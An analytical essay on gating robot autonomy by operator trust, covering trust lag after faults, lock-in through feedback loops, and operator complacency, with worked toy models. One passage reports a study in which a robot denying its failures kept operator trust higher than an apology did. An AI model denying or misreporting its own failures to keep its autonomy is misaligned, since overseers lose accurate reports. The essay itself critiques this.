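### When trust barely moves

Suppose an operator trusts good robots only slightly more than bad ones, so that capability (c) from 0.5 to 1.0 maps evenly onto trust from 0.70 to 0.80. A robot with c = 0.75 gets trust of 0.75, so a gate that measured trust perfectly would make the right decision every time.

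Real gates work from estimates, and on this compressed scale an error of 0.05 in estimated trust is equivalent to an error of 0.25 in capability. For example, estimating trust at 0.77 instead of 0.72 wrongly opens the gate for a robot with c = 0.6, and estimating it at 0.74 instead of 0.79 wrongly shuts the gate for a robot with c = 0.95. If trust equalled capability, an error of 0.05 could cause a wrong decision only when c was between 0.70 and 0.80, and would lose at most 0.2 points per task. On the compressed scale, the same error can cause a wrong decision when c is anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0, and can lose up to a full point per task.

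Modelling random errors in the estimate gives a better idea of the overall effect. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the robot is good (c = 0.95) in half of all situations and poor (c = 0.6) in the rest, then on the compressed scale the gate opens in about 79 per cent of the good situations and 27 per cent of the poor ones. The average score is 0.23 points per task. With full resolution, it would be almost exactly 0.4.

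Even with poor resolution, the gate earns the team 0.23 points, more than the 0.1 it would earn by always letting the robot act alone. This advantage shrinks as the estimates get worse and disappears when the standard deviation reaches about 0.2. Better measurement of trust would therefore help this operator's gate a great deal, but it would not help an operator who does not distinguish between two functions.

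Resolution also varies between people. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while others' changed relatively little. They suggest, as a possibility for further research, that people with a trusting disposition may be better at adjusting their trust. If people differ this much, a gate that works well with one operator may be unreliable with another, even if both have the same average level of trust.

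Resolution may also vary along the scale. Some evidence indicates that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level include 90, 70 and 60 per cent. These estimates come from different systems, and the 70 per cent figure is from research on drivers with imperfect traffic information.

A sudden drop in trust would be an excellent signal for a threshold gate if it happened exactly where the robot stopped being worth using, which is 75 per cent with the running payoffs. If trust collapses at 90 per cent instead, the gate shuts out a robot with c = 0.85 that would have earned 0.4 points per task. If it doesn't collapse until 60 per cent, the gate may stay open for a robot with c = 0.7, which loses 0.2 points per task.

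Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse, because the timing and consequences of failures and the operator's expectations also matter. A designer therefore can't look up the level at which trust will collapse. In the experiments they review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, which makes sense because an operator can learn to work around a constant error. So trust may reflect how predictable a robot is, even though the gate should depend on how often it succeeds.

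### Does well-matched trust lead to better performance?

The case against the gate assumes that mismatched trust does real harm. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people with better-calibrated trust perform better. Participants used an automated aid that was 80, 85, 90 or 95 per cent reliable, with the reliability rising or falling between blocks of trials. Calibration was only weakly associated with task performance and with detecting the aid's failures.

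This result helps defenders of the gate, since errors in trust matter less if well-calibrated people hardly do better than others. The narrow range of reliability may explain it. With the running payoffs, an aid would be worth using at all four reliability levels, so people with quite different levels of trust could sensibly make the same choice.

That explanation doesn't work as well for Shaw's drones. One of them was accurate only 70 per cent of the time, below the 75 per cent break-even point, but the students whose trust distinguished it from the others did not perform meaningfully better. Perhaps they didn't act on the distinction, whereas a gate would have. Weak effects in experiments where people make their own decisions therefore don't show whether trust errors would be harmless or serious under a gate.

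Newer studies measure calibration more carefully. Measuring it requires comparing people's trust with the machine's actual performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* instead asked people whether their trust was about right, which is a poor substitute because people who overtrust a machine often think their trust is justified. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) assesses people's sensitivity to reliability separately from their calibration, a distinction close to the one between resolution and calibration.

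Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a game to measure trust, reliance and capability together. A player shares the job of sorting puzzle pieces with a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them in time. The player chooses how much to delegate and rates their trust in the robot after every 20 pieces. Because each player would work with the robot at all three levels of capability, the game could measure resolution as well as calibration. The paper does not report any results.

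*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports results for medical advice, not for robots. 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. The researchers measured calibration as the difference between each person's trust ratings and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. They also varied what people learned about the system beforehand. The only information that reliably affected calibration was a warning that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the AI's prediction. The warning affected only the ratings of individual cases, not overall trust in the system.

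The participants also had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. This gives some support for simplifying trust to an expected success rate.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. But the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses, so participants had no direct way to find out when the AI was wrong.

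## How far does trust lag behind a robot's failures and recoveries?

After a robot breaks down or is repaired, a trust gate acts on an outdated opinion of it until the operator's trust catches up. Experiments since the early 1990s show roughly how long this takes, and also that trust can change when the robot's capability hasn't.

### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Most research on how trust changes over time starts from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants operated a pasteurisation plant made up of two pumps and a heater, completing 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

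Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give it with its coefficients:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust + 0.062 × (performance now − 0.210 × previous performance) − 0.740 × (fault now − 0.400 × previous fault)

Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is a code from 1 to 4 for the size of the pump's error, which averaged between 15 and 35 per cent. "Previous" means one trial earlier, because adding trials from further back did not improve the fit.

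The coefficient of 0.570 means that trust moves about 43 per cent of the way to its new settling level on each trial. If the largest fault occurs on a single trial and the plant's performance doesn't change, trust drops by 2.96 points at once, according to this equation. It is 0.50 points below its old level on the next trial and 0.29 below on the one after. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 2.96 points to 3.46, then 3.75, and levels off at about 4.1. In practice, performance would suffer too, which would make both losses larger.

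Lee and See call a fault acute if the automation returns to its former capability, and chronic if it stays impaired. Trust declined and then recovered after acute faults. With chronic faults, trust declined only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

That recovery could cause a gate to grant autonomy when it shouldn't. An operator who has learned to set a faulty pump slightly high may be right to trust it while they control the setting. If the gate responds to the renewed trust by letting the pump run alone, the operator no longer corrects the error and it returns.

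The experiment may make trust look more responsive than it is in ordinary work. Its instructions told participants to assess "the plant's performance" by how predictable and dependable it was and how much faith and trust they had in it. As *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out, this wording may have encouraged them to tie their ratings to performance.

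Other experiments in the series looked at when people used the automation. Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports a time-series model that explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The model also included self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation, so these figures don't show how well faults and performance predict trust itself.

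Changes in control can lag for reasons other than trust. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. A gate would remove this reluctance, which is an advantage over leaving the switch to the operator, but it would not shorten the delay in trust.

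### How much does one failure count?

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults, so Yang and colleagues tested what happens when failures are common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants answered, saw a computer's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and rated their trust in the computer. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The recommendations were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

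| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

On these averages, it takes two to four good recommendations to make up for one bad one. The size of the change in trust also depended on the person's own answers. A bad recommendation did less damage when the person ignored it and got the answer right anyway, and a good one earned more trust when the person's first answer had been wrong. An operator who catches a robot's mistakes in time may therefore lose less trust in it than one who suffers the consequences of the same mistakes.

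Not everyone loses trust faster than they gain it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, October 2025), by a different team from the one behind the penguin game, reports on 51 people who each supervised a simulated group of robots. The robots moved in a ring through a square 50 kilometres wide, looking for 30 survivors. A wider ring searched faster but was more likely to miss someone. Each supervisor set the ring's width with a slider while also doing subtractions, and reported rises and falls in trust in steps of 5 percentage points.

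The researchers fitted a simpler equation related to Lee and Moray's, with separate coefficients for good and poor performance, and grouped people by how fast their trust changed in each case. They classed 59.2 per cent as ambivalent, meaning their trust rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 32.6 per cent were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8.2 per cent were optimistic, with the opposite pattern. These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the groups seem to leave out two participants.

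The speed at which trust adjusts varies widely with the group and the robot's performance. In the pessimistic group's equation, trust closes 1.2 per cent of the gap to its settling level per time step when performance is poor and 0.3 per cent when it is good. The optimistic group's figures are 0.4 per cent for poor performance and 2.9 per cent for good.

The labels describe only speed, though. The ambivalent group's trust responded nearly three times as strongly to poor performance as to good, much like the asymmetry in the picture experiment. In the pessimistic group's equation, the coefficient on performance is negative. This would mean that a worse search raises trust slightly, so the equation probably doesn't capture what moved those people's trust.

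The 2025 study agrees with the 1992 work that a simple lag describes trust reasonably well, since adding trust from two steps back made little difference to the predictions. But the best-fitting equations for the three groups also averaged the robots' performance over the previous 90 or 120 seconds, which adds to the lag. The longest period the researchers tried was 120 seconds.

A single measurement of how fast an operator's trust changes may not be enough to adjust the gate for that operator. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to one session and tested them on a second. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the worst prediction errors were smaller with a group's shared model than with models fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues think this is because people responded differently in the two sessions. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making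 Task* (2022) also mentions an earlier classification of people into rational decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. An oscillator's trust would be hard to describe with any fixed speed.

According to Lee and See, people trust and use automation less if it was unreliable at the start, even after it improves. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. Two operators could therefore trust the same robot differently today because one of them first used it when it was performing badly.

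### The delay in a gate

To see how the delay affects the allocation of control, suppose that the operator updates their trust once per task. Each update moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards the robot's capability, 0.1 when trust is falling and 0.05 when it is rising. The gate's threshold is 0.75, as before.

A robot with c = 0.95 now develops a fault that cuts its capability to 0.50. After n updates, trust is:

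0.50 + 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ

Trust falls to 0.766 after five updates and 0.739 after six, so the robot does six tasks alone before the gate shuts. With the payoffs in the running example, it loses an average of 1 point on each task. A fault that lasts five tasks or fewer never shuts the gate.

If the fault lasts long enough for trust to sink to 0.50, and a repair then restores the robot to 0.95, trust after n further updates is:

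0.95 − 0.45 × 0.95ⁿ

The gate reopens after 16 updates. Until then, the team forgoes 0.8 points per task, or 12.8 in total, compared with the 6 points it lost when the fault began. Because trust recovers slowly, disuse is the more damaging error here, although a heavier penalty for failure could reverse that.

After a shorter fault, trust has less ground to recover:

| Tasks before the repair | Trust at the repair | Tasks before the gate reopens |
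|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 14 |
| very many | 0.50 | 16 |

These recovery times assume that the operator still sees how well the robot performs, which may not be true once the gate has shut.

The fractions are only illustrations. In Lee and Moray's equation, trust closes 43 per cent of the gap each time. At that speed, the gate would shut after two tasks and reopen two tasks after the repair. So the delay may be too short to matter much with clear feedback and a rating after every trial.

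The lag may be much longer for an operator who has seen the robot succeed many times. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) cites evidence that the average person's trust stabilises with repeated use. This could happen if each new outcome counts for less as experience accumulates. In the simplest version, trust equals the robot's share of successes so far. If the robot has succeeded in 19 of 20 tasks when its capability drops to 0.50, trust falls to the threshold after about 16 more tasks on average. If it has succeeded in 95 of 100, this takes about 80 more. Both operators' trust was perfectly calibrated before the fault, but the gate would stay open five times as long for the more experienced one.

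Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to help decide how much of a pilot's workload to give to an aircraft's automation, which is close to a trust gate. In their simulated three-hour attack mission, a decision aid failed twice, for five minutes each time, and then recovered fully. The model predicted that trust would return to 90 per cent of its maximum about 15 minutes after the second repair for an experienced pilot and about 21 minutes after it for an inexperienced one.

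These are predictions, not observations of pilots. Raeth and Reising stretched the original fault scale well beyond the data and added assumptions about memory and danger from their reading of the literature. They also acknowledge that the pasteurisation plant ran much more slowly than combat. Still, the example shows how a five-minute fault could reduce the automation's role for much longer, at a time when the pilot badly needs help.

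### A slow signal can be useful

Defenders of the gate can argue that a delay also filters out bad luck. The calculation above assumed that the operator sees the robot's capability directly, but real operators see only successes and failures. A robot with c = 0.95 fails on average once in 20 tasks even when nothing is wrong with it. If trust reacted strongly to each failure, the gate would repeatedly restrict a good robot's autonomy.

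Suppose instead that trust starts at 0.95, and that each success moves it a fixed fraction of the way to 1 and each failure moves it a fixed fraction of the way to 0. If the downward fraction is 0.43, a single failure lowers trust to 0.54, and the gate stays shut for the next two tasks. If the downward fraction is 0.1, the gate shuts only after three failures in a row. The chance that any three given tasks all fail is 1 in 8,000 when c = 0.95, but 1 in 8 when c has dropped to 0.50. Chance failures therefore rarely shut the gate when trust falls this slowly, but a serious fault still can.

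Whether a slow signal is worth the delay depends on how often the robot really breaks down. By the earlier calculation, the team loses 18.8 points over a long fault and repair with the slow operator's gate, and 3.6 points with the fast one. The fast gate loses at most 1.6 points for each chance failure, or 0.08 points per task. At that rate, false alarms would take at least 190 tasks to cancel its 15.2-point advantage. A slow signal is better for a robot that breaks down very rarely, and a fast one is better for a robot whose capability changes several times in a mission.

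Filtering works less well when failures count for more than successes. If each failure moves trust by 0.1 of the gap and each success by only 0.05, the average gain equals the average loss when trust is:

c ÷ (2 − c)

This is below the robot's capability unless the robot is perfect. It gives trust of 0.54, 0.67 and 0.82 for robots with c = 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. People in the picture experiment finished with average trust ratings of 57, 74 and 82 at those levels of reliability. That is surprisingly close for such a crude model, although a trust rating isn't quite an expected success rate.

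So the asymmetry can cause lasting distrust as well as slow recovery. With a threshold of 0.75, this operator's average trust would open the gate only for robots with c above 0.86, which would exclude some worth using. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would correct for this operator's average trust, but it suits only people who weigh failures twice as heavily as successes, and the 2025 study suggests that operators differ a good deal.

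A designer can smooth out fluctuations in estimated trust by averaging it over several tasks, but no comparable technique will make an operator's trust change faster when it is slow to change.

### When trust moves and capability doesn't

Trust does not always move towards the robot's capability, which makes a delay harder to handle. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, June 2025) showed how much trust can depend on what a robot says after it fails. In a simulated hospital, a person counted medicines and decided, 60 times, whether to send a robot to make a delivery alone or steer it there by hand. The robot always had a 75 per cent chance of success when sent alone.

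After a failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used data from 16 people to fit a model with hidden states of high and low trust, like the one in the shelf-picking experiment.

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
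| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Trust was best preserved when the robot denied making a mistake and blamed the room information or the absence of anyone to receive the delivery. Once trust was low, only a long explanation had much chance of restoring it. Denial preserved trust much better than an apology did, but the sample is too small to be confident that it was better than a short explanation.

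If a gate opened whenever trust was high, these messages would determine how long the robot kept its autonomy. After three failures, ignoring any trust regained in between, the gate would still be open for 68 per cent of operators whose robot denied its failures but only 30 per cent of those whose robot apologised, even though the robots would be equally capable.

The scoring makes this worse. A successful delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. Sending the robot was therefore worth, on average:

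0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Participants would have scored more by steering every time, but those with high trust sent the robot on all the easy deliveries and 91 per cent of the hard ones. They may have thought that avoiding the effort of steering was worth the lost points. Judged by the score alone, though, they trusted the robot too much, and denial was the message most likely to keep their trust too high. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when it would deceive people, but even an honest denial could keep trust high enough for a gate to let a robot work alone when it should not.

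Trust changed even when participants saw no result from the robot. In the model, high trust became low with a probability of 0.86 after a delivery by hand. The researchers interpret this as people lowering their trust further once they had chosen manual control. The drop may also be partly an effect of the method, since the model infers trust from those same choices.

Physical robots can also regain trust without doing the job any better. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The apology restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in the task where the robot fetched materials and 38 per cent in the one where it gathered information. Most of the recovery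 was in answers to questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. A gate that used the total score would therefore count an apology as evidence that the robot could do the task.

Trust can also fall without good reason. In driving simulators, people's trust in an automated car dipped when it prompted them to take over at a known limit of the system, even though the car was working as designed. Trust recovered as the drive continued without errors, both after these prompts and after real malfunctions.

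In the most troubling cases, people see a robot fail and follow it anyway. Naderi and colleagues mention emergency-evacuation studies in which people under pressure followed unreliable robots. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues reported that people followed an evacuation robot they had already seen make mistakes. This doesn't prove that their trust was high, because someone in a hurry to leave a building may follow a robot for lack of a better idea. But a gate that inferred trust from behaviour would still give the robot more autonomy during the emergency.

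## Does the feedback loop correct trust errors or lock them in?

An operator can correct mistaken trust only by learning how the robot performs, and a trust gate affects how much of that performance the operator sees. The recovery times in the delay example assumed that a repaired robot keeps showing that it works, but it may be unable to do so if the gate has taken away its tasks.

### Around the loop

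Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Trust affects whether the operator relies on the robot, reliance determines what the operator sees it do, and those observations change trust. Someone who distrusts a machine is unlikely to use it, so they learn little about it and their trust is unlikely to grow.

How much this matters depends on whether operators can see the machine's work when they aren't relying on it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, contrast a radar with the automatic sorter in a photocopier. Air traffic controllers can always see how well the radar is working, even when they don't accept its information, but people can see what the sorter can do only while they are using it. Operators can usually check information-gathering automation without relying on it, but they can judge automation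 that carries out actions only after it has acted.

As with the photocopier's sorter, an operator can judge a search robot's navigation only while it is in use. An operator who steers with a joypad never finds out whether the planner would have reached the victim sooner or hit a wall. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant did not recover fully when the automation's reliability improved.

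Operators can also misjudge their own skill, because someone who always leaves the driving to the robot doesn't find out how well they would drive. In the experiment that Gao and Lee modelled, people's self-confidence rose significantly when they ran a plant by hand during faults in the automation.

When trust is high, the robot acts often, which gives the operator many chances to see how it performs. But Lee and See argue that operators may check highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing even if occasional faults occur.

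Operators can learn about a machine without first trusting it. They sometimes explore, knowingly accepting worse performance for a while to find out how the automation behaves. They also listen to other people, whose claims can restore confidence in a machine whether or not they are true. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this.

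### What the gate changes

A trust gate replaces the link from trust to reliance. It doesn't change the other links, but they now depend on a different decision rule.

Even without a gate, operators' use of automation rises fairly steeply with trust. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the chance that an operator uses automatic control rises along an S-shaped curve as trust increases relative to self-confidence. With both scored from 0 to 1, the chance is 25 per cent when trust is 0.3 below self-confidence, 61 per cent when the two are equal and 88 per cent when trust is 0.3 above.

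The 25 per cent matters for learning. Suppose a robot has capability c = 0.95, the operator's trust is 0.6, and trust moves a twentieth of the way towards c each time the operator sees the robot work. If the operator lets it work on a quarter of tasks, trust reaches 0.75 after about 45 tasks. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would stop the robot from working on any tasks, so trust would stay at 0.6. It would also rule out exploration, since an operator who doesn't trust the robot could no longer try it out of curiosity.

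The software's estimate of trust can get stuck as well. If the software estimates trust from overrides, it gets no new data when the robot never acts alone. An operator who has come to trust the robot on a colleague's recommendation may have no way to show it.

### A simple model of lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which the allocation of control withholds the evidence that would correct the operator's trust. The following model illustrates how a gate could cause it. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes the following:

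- When the gate is shut, the robot never acts alone, so the operator gets no evidence and trust does not change.
- When the gate is open, the operator notices a share 1 − mT of the robot's failures. Here m no longer means the share of failures caught, as it did earlier, but how strongly trust reduces monitoring.
- The operator counts every unnoticed failure as a success.
- The operator notices failures too late to prevent the damage, so each one costs 3 points. Any robot with c below 0.75 therefore loses points when it acts alone.

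With the gate open, the robot appears to succeed at this rate:

1 − (1 − c) × (1 − mT)

Trust moves towards this apparent success rate and settles where the two are equal:

T = c ÷ (1 − m × (1 − c))

For a robot with c = 0.7 and an operator with m = 0.8, trust settles at 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92. At that level, the operator notices only about a quarter of the failures, and the robot's apparent success rate matches the operator's trust.

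| Capability | m | Starting trust | What happens to trust | Gate | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | rises to 0.92 | stays open | loses 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | stays at 0.6 | stays shut | 0, the best available |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | falls below 0.75 | shuts | 0 once shut |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | rises to 0.99 | stays open | gains 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | stays at 0.6 | stays shut | forgoes 0.8 |

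The first two operators have the same robot and the same habits, but one ends up trusting it far too much and the other never lets it act. The second operator's result is right only by luck, because the same trust of 0.6 also permanently prevents the excellent robot in the last row from acting.

With m = 0, the operator notices every failure regardless of how much they trust the robot, so overtrust corrects itself. Trust falls toward 0.7, and the gate shuts as soon as trust drops below 0.75.

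In the model, a gate can also amplify an error over time. With m = 0.8 and c = 0.7, an operator whose trust starts at 0.74 stays there, while one who starts at 0.76 ends at 0.92. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18, and the robot has no autonomy under the first operator and full autonomy under the second.

Monitoring doesn't have to be very poor for this to happen. When c = 0.7, the gate stays open for anyone who starts above the threshold if m is above about 0.22, which corresponds to noticing 83 per cent of failures at the threshold. When m = 0.8, even a robot that fails six out of ten tasks keeps its autonomy. Trust settles at 0.77, and the robot loses 1.4 points per task.

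### How much depends on the assumptions?

Overtrust lasts in the model mainly because the operator assumes the robot has succeeded whenever they don't notice a failure. This assumption is sometimes realistic, as when the officers of the Royal Majesty took a silent alarm to mean that the ship's position was right. But an operator who knows they looked at only a third of the tasks could judge the robot by that third. If they chose which tasks to look at without regard to how the robot was doing, their trust would still move towards 0.7, though more slowly.

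The harm from overtrust also depends on when the operator notices a failure. If noticing a failure always prevented the damage, the robot with c = 0.7 would roughly break even at trust 0.92, earning 0.04 points per task. Under full monitoring it would earn 0.7 points per task, and shutting the gate would be a mistake. The model's conclusion that overtrust is harmful therefore applies mainly to work where failures do damage before anyone can intervene.

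Luck makes distrust a bigger problem than the table suggests. Real operators see individual successes and failures, and a bad run can lead them to shut the gate on a good robot. In the delay example, an operator whose trust fell quickly would shut the gate after a single failure and reopen it two tasks later. That brief closure seemed acceptable in return for reacting quickly to real faults. But if a shut gate stops all evidence, it never reopens. A robot with c = 0.95 has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once in 20 tasks, so most such operators would permanently shut the gate on a good robot within 20 tasks. Slow trust looked worse in the delay example, but it has an important advantage here because a single failure is less likely to shut the gate.

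A proportional gate is less likely to lock in distrust, because a robot that is trusted only a little still does some work. But trust that starts low rises slowly. Suppose trust in a robot with c = 0.95 starts at 0.1, and the operator sees everything the robot does. If the robot worked on every task, trust would reach 0.75 after 29 tasks. Under a proportional gate with autonomy equal to trust, that would take about 74 tasks.

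### Does distrust really stay put?

Fox and Boehm-Davis found evidence that a bad start has lasting effects when they studied drivers' reactions to imperfect traffic information from a navigation system. Lee and See suggest that feedback may explain the effect, because people avoid a system they distrust and so come to trust and use it even less.

Ordinary memory could produce much the same pattern, though. Suppose trust is the share of advice that has been correct so far, and a driver sees every outcome. After 20 pieces of advice at 50 per cent reliability and 10 at 90 per cent, trust would be 0.63, well below the current reliability of 0.90. If the 20 at 90 per cent came first, followed by 10 at 50 per cent, trust would be 0.77, well above the current 0.50. In both cases, early experience still affects trust even though the driver has seen all the evidence. To show lock-in, an experiment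 would have to compare people who can avoid a system they distrust with people who see its results whether or not they trust it.

Gao and Lee made this comparison in a simulation. In their model, trust follows the operator's beliefs about the automation, and self-confidence follows the operator's beliefs about their own skill. The operator switches modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence becomes large enough. They simulated automation that outperformed manual control, broke down and then recovered. Some simulated operators could see the automation's capability at all times, and others only while using it.

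The two groups behaved alike until the automation recovered, but then the group that could see the automation all along returned to it sooner. Gao and Lee think this could help explain why trust in the pump controller failed to recover fully, while participants in some other experiments did not delay using automation after it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but those experiments also differed in other ways, and the comparison between the two groups involved no human participants.

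In Gao and Lee's model, unlike the lock-in model, the operator's belief about the automation drifts back towards its starting value when the automation is out of sight. For example, suppose an operator starts with trust of 0.85, which falls to 0.6 after some failures and shuts the gate. If trust then recovers by 2 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.85 per task, the gate reopens after 46 tasks. If the operator had started at 0.6, trust would not drift above 0.6 and the gate would stay shut.

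Drift would help a robot that had since been repaired. A robot that was still faulty would regain its autonomy, fail again and lose it, so the gate would neither settle on the right level of autonomy nor lock in the wrong one.

There isn't much evidence that such drift occurs. Adding a moderate amount of drift improved the model's fit by 5 per cent in one of four experimental conditions and not at all in the other three. Drift could affect only beliefs about manual control in that experiment, because every trial began with the automation running and participants could always see how it was performing. It is uncertain whether trust in an idle robot fades, recovers or stays the same.

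If trust does stay near its starting level, that level matters a great deal, and it can have little to do with the robot. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a written description of the automation's purpose led operators to trust it highly from the start. In another, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. A gate could therefore let the same robot act autonomously for a long time with one crew and never with another. High initial trust isn't always an advantage, because people who expect perfect performance may abandon a machine when they discover that it makes mistakes.

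### Do trusting operators stop looking?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known evidence on monitoring. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice when it failed to detect one. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

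After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. This difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task. So operators can stop looking for failures within a single session, which is soon enough to matter on a search mission, where steering and other tasks also compete for attention.

The experiment supports the lock-in model less directly than it may seem. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor as well as people whose automation was always good. If trust alone controlled monitoring, the people with poor automation should have stayed alert. Consistent performance by the automation seems to reduce attention too, perhaps because people settle into a routine.

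Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, reproduced these results with a simulated network that learns from experience. Their model accounts for the decline in monitoring, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of returning control to the operator at intervals. Gao and Lee contrast this kind of model, which focuses on inputs and outputs, with their own, which also predicts trust and self-confidence. If monitoring can decline without a change in trust, low monitoring doesn't prove that the operator overtrusts the robot. But the consequence for a gate could be the same, because the operator still misses the failures that would have lowered trust.

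Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe a loop close to the one in the lock-in model. When an operator fails to check the automation and nothing bad happens, the operator becomes more likely to skip checks in future. An obvious failure has the opposite effect. They also conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it, so a gate's designer can't assume experienced crews will keep checking.

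Watching the robot less can still be sensible, since checking takes effort and even an optimal monitor would miss some failures. In the lock-in model, operators can avoid overtrust if they remember how rarely they check and allow for the failures they miss. Otherwise, they will count those failures as successes.

### Does autonomy itself raise trust?

If giving a robot more autonomy makes its operator trust it more, gating autonomy on trust would make the loop reinforce itself, even if monitoring did not change.

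In *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested this with 24 people who remotely guided a robot arm along a curved path while tapping a rhythm. The arm's movement was a weighted average of the person's input and the robot's. The robot's share was 0 or 20 per cent in one round and 60 or 80 per cent in the other, and half the participants did the low-autonomy round first. The researchers did not tell participants the level, but they noticed the difference.

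Trust was clearly higher in the high-autonomy round, although participants had less control. But the robot's own input followed the path very accurately, so more autonomy also meant better tracking. The result therefore doesn't show that autonomy raises trust regardless of the robot's ability. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been more comfortable with better performance, and suggest testing a less skilled robot. When the robot is accurate, higher trust is at least partly a correction.

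The low-autonomy round is a bigger problem for a gate. If the robot's input is exact, the arm's error is the operator's error multiplied by the operator's share of control. An operator who strays 5 centimetres from the path produces an error of 1 centimetre when the robot has 80 per cent of the control, but 4 centimetres when it has 20 per cent. At zero autonomy, the arm's error equals the operator's.

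Participants who tracked the path poorly also tended to report less trust in the robot. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation (−0.56) from both rounds together, so it partly reflects the difference between high and low autonomy, but it still suggests that operators may blame a robot for errors that are mostly their own. If a gate set the robot's share of control in proportion to trust, distrust would reduce that share, the arm would track the path less accurately, and the operator might then trust the robot even less. This would be worse than the lock-in model, in which a distrusted robot keeps whatever trust it has.

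The study tests only one link of the loop, the effect of autonomy on trust. The researchers set the autonomy levels themselves and did not adjust them to participants' trust, so the study does not show that this spiral happens.

### When visible failures correct trust

On the other hand, there is strong evidence that people lose trust in machines they see fail. Trust fell sharply after pump faults in Lee and Moray's experiment, and it fell after every kind of bad recommendation in Yang and colleagues' picture experiment. Lee and See describe a study in which people delegated control of a pump either to automation or to what they believed was another person. Trust dropped quickly in both cases when performance declined. Lee and See also conclude that a machine's worst behaviour tends to influence trust most, which should help an operator notice that a robot has too much freedom.

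In many of these experiments, though, participants could hardly miss the failures. The picture experiment revealed the right answer after every choice, which corresponds to m = 0 in the lock-in model. It shows that trust responds to failures people know about, but it can't show how many failures they would notice if they had to look for them.

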